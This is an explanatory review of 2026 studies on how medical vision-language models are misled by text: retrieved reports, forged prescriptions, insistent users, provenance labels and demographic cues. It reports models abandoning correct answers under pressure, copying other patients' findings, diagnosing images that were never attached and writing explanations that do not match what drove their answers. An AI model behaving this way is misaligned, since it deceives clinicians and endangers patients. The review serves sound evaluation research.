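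Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point in the most robust model and by 17 points in the least robust. The published harmful flip rates range from 0.9% to 21.1%, but the denominator problem recurs. Janus-Pro-7B fell from 70% accuracy to 53%, so at least 24% of its correct answers must have become wrong, more than the highest rate published for it. If the rates are again shares of all cases, the true range is about 1% to 30% of initially correct answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were at the low end.

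One of the five reports, from an earlier chest X-ray, does not belong in a test of irrelevant text because it is evidence about the current X-ray. This is particularly true for slow changes such as an enlarged heart, which was the finding in about a fifth of the abnormal cases. A reader who learns that the heart looked normal six months ago should want slightly clearer signs before calling it enlarged now. The researchers compared results by the number of reports, not their type, so this report's share of the losses is unknown.

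The frontier models lost little accuracy, but this is also weak evidence that they rely on the image. The current report stayed in the prompt throughout, and both models had reached 83% from text alone in the same study, so they only had to identify the current report to keep their accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' MC-CXR test, the prompt contained an earlier report but no current one. When that report was misleading, it overturned 61% of correct answers on average, though the models and questions were different.

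### Rewording the question and reordering the scan

Some answers change even when nobody adds a document. Restrepo and colleagues asked the same question in four formats: a plain question, step-by-step instructions to an assistant, a formal consultation request and a checklist. They measured agreement between the four sets of answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if all the answers match and 0 if they match no more often than by chance. When "normal" and "abnormal" are equally common answers, a kappa of 0.75 means that the answers to any two formats match in about 88% of cases.

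Kappa ranged from 0.05 for Janus-Pro to 0.80 for Qwen2-VL, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro just above 0.75. In the experiment with old reports, which used slightly different prompts, it ranged from 0.23 for LLaVA-1.5 to 0.96 for Gemini. A model that copies its answer from the report will give the same answer in any format, so high agreement does not show that the model read the image. Qwen2-VL gave the most consistent answers in the first comparison but scored 50% from the image alone. The formats may also differ in more than style, because the researchers describe a role-play version with an instruction to prioritize the image over the report.

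The order of images and answer options also affects models' answers. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four VLMs can tell a glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, from a brain metastasis, which has spread from a cancer elsewhere. The 90 patients were split evenly between the two diseases, and laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. The models received each MRI scan as a series of slices and could answer "unsure". The researchers reversed the order of the slices, swapped the order of the two diagnoses or reworded the prompt. In each cell of the table, the first flip rate is for scans taken with a contrast dye, and the second is for T2 scans, which highlight swelling.

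| Model | Slices reversed | Diagnoses named in opposite order | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% / 14.4% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 5.6% / 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% / 21.1% | 6.7% / 11.1% | 3.3% / 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8% / 16.7% | 14.4% / 16.7% | 8.9% / 5.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9% / 48.9% | 59.1% / 67.8% | 19.3% / 27.8% |

None of these changes altered the images. MedGemma-27B, the medical model, was by far the least stable. On T2 scans, naming the diagnoses in the opposite order turned 55.8% of its correct answers into wrong or "unsure" ones. With the original order, its accuracy on these scans was only 47.8% and it answered "unsure" for a third of the patients, so many of its diagnoses were probably close to guesses. The lowest rate, 5.6%, represents only five patients and is below the 7% to 11% of answers that changed when Lee and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 twice on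 identical input.

The reversal also changed which side of the brain GPT-5.4 placed the tumour on in up to 20.5% of T2 cases, although the individual slices were not mirrored. When the researchers repeated two of the changes on 100 patients from another collection, asking GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B about tumour grade, they found flip rates between 3% and 26%.

They also removed every slice on which specialists had marked tumour or swelling. On the contrast scans, MedGemma still named a tumour type in 76.1% of cases, Gemini in 58.9% and GPT-5.4 in 26.7%. A neuroradiologist who examined 30 of the scans with those slices removed answered "unsure" every time.

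A 10% flip rate after adding a document is weak evidence that the document swayed the model if reversing the order of the image slices changes as many answers.

### Reports retrieved from similar patients

Retrieval-augmented generation can add text that is detailed, fluent and wrong for the patient. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects report writing. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general-purpose open-weight model from 2023, write reports for 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. It wrote each report three times: with the image alone, with the reports of the three most similar X-rays from other patients added, and with three reports added that the researchers chose because they shared no finding with the X-ray.

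A program extracted 14 types of finding from each generated report and from the radiologist's original. The researchers summarised the match as a clinical F1 score,

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of findings that appear in both reports, FP the number that only the model reported and FN the number that only the radiologist reported. A perfect match scores 1.

| Retrieved reports | Clinical F1 | Generated reports with an unsupported finding | Generated reports with an unsupported finding that also appears in the retrieved text | Generated reports with a copied passage |
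|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| From similar X-rays | 0.402 | 80% | 76% | 95% |
| Mismatched | 0.043 | 98% | 98% | 100% |

Copying explains both the rise and the fall in F1. A passage counts as copied if it has at least eight consecutive words that appear in the retrieved reports but not in the radiologist's original. The longest ran to 70 words. Some contained details that could only belong to another patient, such as the position of a catheter or the statement "right breast is absent". In 55 of the 100 cases, the reports from similar X-rays shared at least one finding with the target, so copying added some true findings and the score rose. The mismatched reports shared none, so copying added false findings and the score fell sharply. The model could produce both results without comparing the text with the image.

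Although the score doubled with reports from similar X-rays, the share of generated reports that contained an unsupported finding rose from 32% to 80%. F1 can stay high despite such errors, because a report with two true findings and one false one still scores 0.8. With mismatched reports, unsupported findings appeared in 67 of the 68 cases that had been free of them.

Three reports mention many findings, so some of the model's mistakes would match them by chance. Idoko and colleagues estimated how often by comparing the image-only reports with the retrieved text, which the model had not seen. The chance rate was 18%, far below the 76% and 98% in the table.

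Healthy patients were especially exposed to false findings. For 24 of the 28 X-rays without any of the findings, the search returned at least one abnormal report. The researchers attribute this to the search software, which matches X-rays mainly on anatomy and on how staff took the picture, and only weakly on disease. The similarity score did not predict harm, so discarding the less similar matches would not reliably prevent it. From the least to the most similar quarter of cases, the rates of copied false findings were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. Selecting retrieved reports whose findings agreed with the patient's worked better, removing 61% of the false findings available for copying and keeping the useful ones. However, the researchers selected these reports using the correct labels, which a hospital would not have until someone had read the X-ray.

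These rates are not a reliable guide to current radiology software. In Restrepo and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 scored no better than chance from the image alone, so it got almost no usable information from the image that could counter the retrieved text. The 100 X-rays came from only 27 patients, and the search covered 400 studies. A larger collection would probably contain closer matches.

### A forged prescription and an insisting user

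Users can also supply false documents, and they may keep arguing when the model disagrees. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 400 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a public set of questions about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user asserted the opposite for up to ten turns, stopping if the model switched its answer.

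The researchers wrote three scripts. In the first, the user only insisted. In the second, the user cited a neighbour, then a nurse, then a doctor, and in the third, radiologists and hospital boards. In half of the conversations, the user also attached an image of a forged prescription with the wrong answer in its "Diagnosis" field. The scan stayed in the conversation, so the model could always check the prescription against it. Half of the conversations also began with a notice that all documents were synthetic. With four small open-weight models, this made 4 × 400 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 19,200 conversations.

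Without the notice, the models abandoned 5,195 of 6,488 correct answers, or 80.1%. The rate was 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 99.6% for MedGemma-4B. Across all conversations, about two thirds of the switches came at the user's first objection. These totals include conversations without a prescription, so they mostly measure the effect of the user's insistence. The prescription's own effect had opposite signs in two of the models:

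| Model | Script | Switched, words only | Switched, with prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Insisting | 45.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Neighbour to doctor | 74.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Specialists | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Insisting | 60.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Neighbour to doctor | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Specialists | 77.7% | 50.9% |

All three decreases for Qwen3-VL-8B are statistically clear, but for Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the large increase in the first row is. MedGemma-4B already switched so often without the prescription that there was little room for an increase.

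Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the prescription makes Qwen3-VL-8B re-examine the image. They point to cases in which the model's first answer was wrong and the user agreed with it. The model switched to the correct answer in 47% of these cases without the prescription and 70% with it. But with only two possible answers, a model that simply chose the opposite of what the prescription supported would produce the same pattern without re-examining the image. A forged prescription that supported a correct answer would help to separate these explanations, because only a model that chose the opposite should abandon that answer.

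Models often changed a correct answer even after recognising that the prescription was worthless. In 915 conversations without the notice, a model dismissed the prescription as evidence and gave the correct answer, but in 362 of these (40%) it later switched. The share was 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Some replies contradicted themselves. When asked whether both kidneys were in view, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "No", then called the prescription's diagnosis a fictional placeholder that did not override the scan, "which clearly shows both kidneys". A monitoring program that searched for expressions of doubt would count such a reply as a success.

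The notice also had mixed effects. Under the specialist script, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's switching rate from 77.8% to 47.3% in conversations that contained no prescription at all. Suspicion of a forged document cannot explain that drop, but the notice also stated that the answers would not affect anyone's care, which may have changed how the model responded to pressure. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the notice raised the rate from 89.4% to 99.6% when a merely insistent user attached the prescription.

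The forgery was crude, with placeholder names and only "YES" or "NO" as the diagnosis. A realistic report might be harder to dismiss. The instructions also did not allow the models to decline, and the user's messages mentioned the prescription, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the picture.

The timing of false evidence may explain some of the variation. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million text-only trials with five open-weight models. When a false medical claim came with the question, invented guidelines and expert consensus raised the share of answers that adopted it from 2.0% to 3.1%. When the user made the claim after the model had answered correctly, the same kind of support lowered the share from 8.7% to 5.7%. The models' written reasoning included closer scrutiny of the sources in the second case. A forged or misfiled document in a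 patient's record normally arrives with the question, as in the first case, where invented support made models more likely to adopt the false claim.

The average after a correct answer hides a split between two Qwen models, similar to the one between Ahmed and colleagues' two Qwen models. A single invented article raised the rate from 7.9% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-72B but lowered it from 4.5% to 1.6% for Qwen3-235B. The developer's training may have changed between the two generations in a way that affects how the models treat cited evidence, but two pairs of models are weak support for that.

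### What the text states and who wrote it

A forged prescription combines a false statement with an apparent author. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two by giving models identical text under different labels. LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B first explained their answers to VQA-RAD questions. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in each explanation, such as whether a finding was present, so that the explanation implied a different answer. The researchers showed each model its altered explanations with the images and counted how often its answers changed.

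| Label on the text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| A senior radiologist's note | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| A medical student's note | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| The model's own earlier finding | 18.4% | 45.9% |

Rewording the explanation without changing a clinical fact altered only 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's, so most of the effect came from the content. Seniority mattered little. The difference between the radiologist and the student was 3.6 points for MedGemma and 1.5 points for LLaVA-Med, which could be chance. Both models followed anonymous "evidence" at least as often as a senior radiologist's note, so an unsigned passage pasted into a record may be as influential as a signed one.

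Telling MedGemma to trust the evidence raised its flip rate from 46.9% to 55.9%, and replacing the scan with a plain grey picture raised it further to 68.3%, so the scan had been preventing some flips. Neither change moved LLaVA-Med's flip rate by more than three points. In both models, altered statements about left and right had much less influence than those about whether a finding was present, but these comparisons rest on only 29 and 38 cases.

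The altered text began as the model's own explanation, so its style may have made the model unusually likely to accept it. Labels of a few words also only weakly imitate a hospital document with a letterhead, a date and a signature.

### Giving in to users more generally

*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared sycophancy across a much wider range of models, testing 24 VLMs on 2,122 medical images with 90 prompts in which a patient, a medical student or a physician suggests a wrong diagnosis. The sycophancy rate, the share of all answers that match the suggestion, was 46.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59.2% for GPT-4.1 and 98.8% for LLaVA-Med. This rate includes cases where the model would have given the same wrong answer without the suggestion. The researchers also kept only prompts that had worked in trial runs, so the rates describe strong pressure rather than ordinary use.

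Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are especially susceptible to authority, but their figures only partly support this. GPT-4o followed an overconfident physician in 46.4% of cases, less often than it followed any other type of user. It followed a patient who cited a hospital in a more developed region in 69.0% of cases. Models gave in more often in specialties where they were less accurate, which is a clearer pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 20% for neurosurgery and 74% for haematology. This fits Barua and colleagues' account that text has more influence when the visual evidence is weak.

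Newer models have replaced all the commercial ones in that comparison. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a test of 20 model configurations on ten electronic patient records, with five levels of pressure. Larger models resisted the pressure much better than small ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 still gave in occasionally.

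If weak visual evidence makes a model easier to sway, one would expect models that use the image well to resist better. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, report the opposite for six open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. To measure how firmly a model's output rests on the image, they blurred each image slightly and then heavily, and compared the model's raw scores for possible next tokens:

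hallucination score = H(softmax(1.5 × ℓ_slight − 0.5 × ℓ_heavy)).

Here ℓ stands for the raw scores, softmax turns them into probabilities, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A low value is meant to indicate little hallucination. The researchers then told the model that a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or official guidelines disagreed with its correct answer. The sycophancy score is the model's initial confidence averaged over all these challenges, counted as zero whenever the model kept its answer.

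Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so models that seemed to hallucinate less tended to give in more. This is weak evidence of a real trade-off, because the 18 points come from only six models, and the correlation across those six was −0.49 and not statistically significant. Confidence also affects both scores, since a confident model has low entropy and receives a larger penalty each time it gives in. On VQA-RAD, LLaVA-1.5 kept less than 1% of its correct answers under all three challenges and Qwen3-VL-8B kept none, so they were about equally easy to sway. LLaVA-1.5 still received a much better sycophancy score, 0.75 against 0.92, mainly because it was less confident.

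The result for Qwen3-VL-8B also conflicts with that of Ahmed and colleagues. In their conversations, the model kept 46% of its correct answers without the notice, often through ten objections. Both studies drew on VQA-RAD but used different questions, instructions and challenges. A published sycophancy rate therefore depends heavily on the test as well as the model.

In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the same model defends an answer better when it has the image. They gave a frontier model 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam, each with either the real image or a blank one of the same size. They then told it that three specialists had agreed on a different answer. The model abandoned 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. A second frontier model abandoned far fewer (34.2% with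 the real image and 36.8% with the blank one), but the image again made little difference. When they only asked the first model whether it was sure, it abandoned 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one.

The first model resisted the specialists' claim so little that an advantage from the image could hardly have shown up. It could also answer most of the questions correctly from the text alone. Four questions avoid that problem because the model had answered them correctly only with the image. It gave up all four correct answers at the first challenge, both when the researchers cited the specialists and when they only asked if it was sure. The study also reports that 99 of 100 changed answers were harmful, but this is almost guaranteed because the researchers selected questions that the model had initially answered correctly.

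With the blank image, the model's responses mentioned the missing picture in 35 of the 60 cases but still gave a confident answer in 29 of them. The model declined to answer in a few cases, but continued pressure led it to answer in every one.

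## When one detail in the record changes

Besides swapping whole reports, researchers have changed single details in the record, including a metadata field, the patient's age, sex or race, and a phrase that mentions a brain scan. Details this small are easy to get wrong in a real record, and staff may never look at them again.

### Authentic or AI-edited

Chiu and colleagues asked VLMs whether a medical image was authentic or AI-edited. An insurer might want this check because a claimant could submit a fabricated X-ray, and a hospital might want it because an altered image could lead to a wrong diagnosis. But if the model calls a genuine X-ray fake, the insurer may reject a valid claim.

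Even without misleading text, radiologists and VLMs have difficulty telling AI-generated X-rays from authentic ones, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. It reports that, with fakes made by ChatGPT, individual radiologists were right 58% to 92% of the time and four VLMs 57% to 85%. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives 82.5% for GPT-5 and 56.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models that Chiu and colleagues also tested. All these judgements were based on the image alone, but in a real claim or hospital file the image comes with metadata, which may include an entry about its origin.

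The test by Chiu and colleagues uses three datasets: chest X-rays from the public NIH-CXR14 collection, skin lesion images from the public ISIC2019 collection, and PediCXR, the private set of children's chest X-rays. Each contains authentic and AI-edited images. The 17 models include medical and general-purpose VLMs, commercial API models, and models trained specifically to detect fakes.

### One X-ray in five conditions

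Suppose a model judges the same authentic chest X-ray five times. The verdicts below are invented, but they follow the average pattern in the study.

1. The model receives only the X-ray and answers "real".
2. It receives the X-ray with basic metadata that do not mention the image's origin, and again answers "real". This run is the reference for the next three.
3. The researchers add a source field that names a hospital. The answer stays "real".
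4. The source field describes the image as AI-preprocessed. The answer is usually still "real", although some models now switch.
5. The source field reads "Edited by Nano Banana", the name of Google's image-editing model. The answer changes to "fake".

The last answer is a harmful flip. The same five conditions apply to the AI-edited images, for which "fake" is the correct answer. Averaged over the 17 models, adding the source field had these effects:

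| Source field | Authentic images judged real | AI-edited images judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Almost no change | Little change |
| AI-preprocessed | Small fall, statistically clear only for NIH-CXR14 | Small rise, statistically clear in all three datasets |
| Edited by Nano Banana | Fall of 55.7 to 66.1 points | Rise of 59.4 to 63.6 points |

Accuracy on authentic images fell by an average of 61.1 percentage points. (Chiu and colleagues write "61.1%", but the figure is a difference between two percentages.) Accuracy cannot start above 100%, so a fall of 55.7 points leaves at most 44.3%, and a fall of 66.1 points leaves at most 33.9%. So in every dataset, the average model with the explicit AI label called most authentic images fake.

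The researchers calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the 17 models, and then the cases within each model. The intervals for the explicit AI label are wide because it affected some models far more than others, but none is close to zero. The label affected MedGemma-27B most, turning 488 of its correct verdicts wrong in NIH-CXR14, 500 in ISIC2019 and 198 in PediCXR.

### Does the label cause every flip?

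The explicit AI label almost certainly affects the model's verdict. While testing a correction method, Chiu and colleagues had MedGemma rejudge the cases it had got wrong, this time with the label neutralised. Its verdict changed in 94.1% to 99.6% of them, depending on the dataset.

The "AI-preprocessed" label changed 223 verdicts by Lingshu-7B, a medical VLM, from correct to wrong across the three datasets. Neutralising the label changed the verdict in only 18% to 20% of these cases. If the label alone had caused the flips, neutralising it should have reversed nearly all of them. In many cases, the model may instead have been close to undecided and answered differently whenever the prompt changed slightly.

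Chiu and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals for the harmful flip rates with the "AI-preprocessed" label are entirely above zero. This is weak evidence of harm, because a harmful flip rate cannot be negative and any instability in the answers makes it positive, even if the label has no effect. The changes in average accuracy are more informative, since random flips in both directions partly cancel out.

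Adding the AI labels raised the share of edited images judged fake, but it also led models to change some correct "fake" judgments to "real". Instability may also explain these changes, since a model that simply followed the label would never make them.

### More fakes caught, but no better detection

The share of edited images that models identified rose by about 60 percentage points with the explicit AI label. A test using only edited images, all truthfully labelled, could make it look as though metadata had greatly improved the models' ability to spot fakes.

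A label that makes a model call more images fake does not necessarily make it better at detecting fakes. To detect fakes, the model must call edited images fake more often than authentic ones. If it calls about 20% of the images in each group fake, it catches 20% of the fakes and clears 80% of the authentic images, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. If a label raises that rate to about 80% in both groups, the model catches 80% of the fakes but clears only 20% of the authentic images, and its balanced accuracy is still 50%.

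The published averages come close to this pattern. The change in balanced accuracy is

(change for edited images + change for authentic images) / 2.

Depending on which published figures are combined, the change ranges from a gain of about 4 points, (63.6 − 55.7)/2, to a loss of about 3, (59.4 − 66.1)/2. The two figures in each calculation may come from different datasets, so the true change in each dataset lies between these limits. The label made "fake" answers much more frequent but hardly helped distinguish edited images from authentic ones.

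A share that rises by 59.4 points cannot have started above 40.6%, so with only the basic metadata, the average model missed most of the edited images in every dataset. The edits all came from one generation pipeline, and those that are easy to produce may be overrepresented, so another editing tool might give a different starting point. That would not undermine the paired comparison, because the image never changes.

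### The final answer and the visual verdict

Each reply contained a final answer and a visual verdict, the model's judgement of the image alone. The models also completed a checklist of five visual points, and Chiu and colleagues marked each point as support for "real", support for "fake" or neutral. Besides the verdict split rate, they calculated

reasoning rewrite rate = harmful flips in which at least one checklist point changes / all harmful flips.

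In the invented case, the model at first describes the X-ray's texture as natural and gives "real" as both its visual verdict and its final answer. After the researchers add "Edited by Nano Banana", the model might still describe the texture as natural and give "real" as its visual verdict, but change its final answer to "fake". Or it might describe the same texture as artificial and give "fake" for both, and only this second reply counts as a rewrite.

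On authentic images, general-purpose and commercial API models more often changed their final answer but kept their visual verdict, while medical VLMs more often changed both. On edited images that models had first judged correctly, the two verdicts usually agreed after the flip, and models differed mainly in how often the checklist changed. These flips were few, so this part of the comparison is less certain.

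The first kind of reply is easier to defend. Where an image came from and what it looks like are separate questions, just as a patient can have a disease that a scan doesn't show. A model can reasonably classify an image as fake because of its label while reporting no visible signs of editing. If it describes natural texture as artificial, it counts the label twice, once as information about the image's origin and again as a visible feature. To a person checking the claim, that description would also look like independent visual confirmation, although it came from the metadata.

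However, the model writes the visual verdict after processing the metadata, so the verdict is not independent of the text. Chiu and colleagues kept the visual verdict and the final decision in the same reply because two separate runs could not show whether the label had altered the visual reasoning or only the final decision. If the metadata also influence the visual verdict, they argue, the split rate underestimates how far the final answer departs from the image.

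Even so, two matching verdicts are ambiguous, because the label may have affected how the model processed the image, or the model may simply have written an explanation that agreed with its conclusion. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, found that text cues changed models' explanations more than visual cues did. Their attribution scores, which measure whether an explanation credits what influenced the answer, averaged 25.0% for proprietary models and 1.4% for open-source ones. A model's description of what it saw is therefore poor evidence of what caused its answer.

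### When a provenance field is good evidence

These flips may not be errors of reasoning. If a reliable system recorded that someone had edited an image with Nano Banana, "fake" would be the right answer even if the edit was invisible. The models had also shown little ability to detect edits from the image alone, so giving the label more weight than the picture was reasonable.

How much weight it deserves depends on how often the label appears on each kind of image:

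likelihood ratio of the label = P(label | edited) / P(label | authentic).

The table applies Bayes' rule to three invented situations. In each, 5% of the images are edited.

| Situation | Edited images with the label | Authentic images with the label | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a labelled image is edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secure system labels nearly every edit | 90% | 0.5% | 180 | 90% |
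| Anyone can add or remove the label | 2% | 1% | 2 | 10% |
| Every image carries the label | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |

In the first situation, a model that ignored the label would discard the best evidence available. A missing label would also be informative, because only about 0.5% of unlabelled images would be edited. In the second, a missing label provides almost no information, since the people who most want to deceive will remove it. In the third, which describes the test, the explicit label appears on both authentic and edited images, so it doesn't help tell them apart. But this cannot be determined from a single case, and the model receives only one at a time.

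The harmful flips therefore show that a verdict can be only as trustworthy as the field it relies on, but they don't prove that the models are irrational. The field's wording doesn't show whether a protected system wrote it or the sender typed it in before uploading the file. A model can use that difference only if software outside the model checks the field's origin, for example through a digital signature, or if the prompt states who could have changed the field.

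A fraudster would want the record to name a hospital, not the editing tool, so an unsecured "Hospital" field deserves little trust. In the study, this field seldom changed the average detection rate, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the models already accepted most edited images as real without it. An unsecured AI label is harder to judge, because someone might add it to discredit a genuine scan, or a program might add it to every file it processes.

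The label "AI-preprocessed" is ambiguous even if it is true. Software can use AI to reduce noise in an authentic scan, so the label does not establish that anyone added or removed a lesion. A cautious response would be to ask what the preprocessing involved, but the model can only answer "real" or "fake".

All three labels appear in an explicit field. Chiu and colleagues describe them as a controlled range of cues that does not cover the variety of real clinical documents. In a hospital, a remark about an image's origin might sit in the middle of a referral letter or contradict another field. The results do not show how models would treat such cases.

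### A diagnosis from age, sex and race

Demographic details are also often useful, because age and sex change the probability of many diseases. Von der Stück and colleagues found that adding these details along with the patient's main complaint made diagnoses more accurate. But demographic details cannot show what is on a scan or substitute for a missing one.

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on requests with a missing image. Each prompt said that one image was attached, although none was, and asked for a description and final diagnosis of "my chest X ray", "my brain MRI" or "my skin mole". Some prompts contained nothing else. Others began with a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", which varied the patient's age (32 or 65), sex and word for race (white, Black or brown). The study ran each of the 12 descriptions and the neutral version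 100 times per image type on each model, for a total of 11,700 requests.

Earlier work had shown that models diagnose images they were not given. Vohra found that the invented diagnosis depends on the patient's description. GPT-5.4 named diseases under all 12 descriptions for each type of image. The table shows its most frequent diagnosis and the share of runs that produced it.

| Description | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
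|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pneumonia, 7% | Meningioma, 1% | Benign mole, 16% |
| White man, 32 | Pneumothorax, 54% | Multiple sclerosis, 70% | Benign mole, 47% |
| White woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 53% | Multiple sclerosis, 72% | Benign mole, 42% |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Neurosarcoidosis, 34% | Benign mole, 43% |
| Black woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Multiple sclerosis, 32% | Benign mole, 50% |
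| White man, 65 | COPD, 41% | Glioma, 63% | Melanoma, 40% |
| White woman, 65 | Hiatal hernia, 43% | Meningioma, 58% | Melanoma, 30% |
| Black man, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | Meningioma, 38% | Seborrhoeic keratosis, 58% |
| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | Meningioma, 61% | Seborrhoeic keratosis, 47% |

Each pair of neighbouring rows differs only in the patient's sex. For a white 32-year-old with a chest X-ray, changing that one word switched the most frequent diagnosis from a collapsed lung to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. Neurosarcoidosis is the form that affects the nervous system. COPD is a chronic lung disease, gliomas and meningiomas are brain tumours, and seborrhoeic keratosis is a harmless skin growth.

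The description also affected whether GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis. For chest X-rays, it gave one in 64% of runs with Black patients, 55% with white patients and 34% with "brown" patients.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused every time for 30 of the 36 combinations of description and image type, and it never named a disease for a brain MRI. But it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs for the 65-year-old white man with a mole, and sarcoidosis in 43 of 100 for the 32-year-old Black man with a chest X-ray. In one reply, it called the sarcoidosis diagnosis "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely named a disease, and it refused even more consistently with most descriptions than with the neutral request.

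To compare a model's answers with and without a description, Vohra used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

P and Q are the shares of each answer in the two sets of runs, and M is their average. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. Without a description, Claude refused to diagnose the mole in all 100 runs. For the 65-year-old white man, it refused in 6 runs and named melanoma in 94. M is then 53% refusals and 47% melanoma, and the formula gives ½ × 0.92 + ½ × 0.75, or about 0.83. This was the largest value in the study, compared with maximums of 0.59 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Gemini.

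### Bias, prevalence or a trigger word

These differences could reflect prejudice in the training data or real differences in how common the diseases are. Melanoma is more common among older white men than in most other groups, and sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans. Vohra concludes that the results cannot separate the two explanations.

Prevalence can explain the direction of the differences better than their size, though. Without an image, a model should estimate the probability of disease from the history alone. A person whose group has several times the usual risk of a rare disease can still be very unlikely to have it. Most moles are benign, including those of 65-year-old white men, and sarcoidosis is rare in every group. If a model knew the prevalence accurately and had to name one condition, it would seldom choose melanoma or sarcoidosis. It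 seems more likely that the models name the disease they associate most distinctively with a description.

Claude's melanoma diagnoses also depended on the wording. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude went from diagnosing melanoma 94% of the time to refusing every time. The same replacement barely affected GPT-5.4, whose most frequent diagnosis for a 65-year-old "brown" woman remained seborrhoeic keratosis (62% before, 65% after). In a separate check, three rewordings of each model's most affected prompt produced divergences of at most 0.08, far less than the demographic descriptions did for Claude and GPT-5.4. But changing "mole" to "lesion" had a large effect on Claude, so a test with only one phrasing can miss a problem or exaggerate it.

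Some of Claude's replies contradicted themselves. Claude had to fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. In 62 of the 94 melanoma replies, it acknowledged in the reasoning field that the image was missing but still entered melanoma as the diagnosis. A person reading the reasoning would probably treat these replies as refusals, but a program that copied the diagnosis field into the patient's record would store a melanoma diagnosis. The form also had a field for whether an image was present, and Claude marked it "true" in all 100 runs.

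The set-up encouraged mistakes because the prompt falsely mentioned an attachment and the form had a field for a diagnosis. But the models could leave that field blank, and often did. The experiment does not show how much age, sex or race would change a diagnosis when the model has the image.

### Mentioning a brain scan

A phrase can shift a model's predictions even if it doesn't name a disease or describe the patient. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) gave 12 open-weight VLMs written patient data and asked them to distinguish people with a condition from people without it. One dataset contained 701 people with depression and 1,071 healthy controls, and the other contained 487 people with cognitive decline and 849 without. The researchers removed entries that would have revealed the answer, such as suicidal thoughts in the depression data.

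They then added a phrase to tell the models that the input included MRI data, but supplied no images or measurements. On four smaller models, they also tried two other phrases, one to announce functional MRI (a scan of brain activity) and one about the weather. The table gives the F1 score for recognising people with depression.

| Model | Patient data only | MRI mentioned | Functional MRI mentioned | Weather mentioned |
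|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.153 | 0.728 | 0.702 | 0.056 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.064 | 0.480 | 0.361 | 0.031 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.000 | 0.255 | 0.186 | 0.000 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.661 | 0.512 |

The weather phrase did not help any of these models, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the effect. Mentioning an MRI raised the F1 score for depression in ten of the 12 models and lowered it in the other two.

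Many answers improved. The published precision and recall imply that Qwen2.5-VL-3B at first recognised about 58 of the 701 people with depression and raised no false alarms. With the MRI phrase, it recognised about 437 and wrongly diagnosed about 62 of the healthy controls. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 81.6%. The phrase contained nothing about any individual, so the useful information must have already been in the patient data. The model had been diagnosing depression far too rarely, and the phrase made it more likely to do so. The probability it gave to depression also rose for both patients and healthy people, which fits this explanation.

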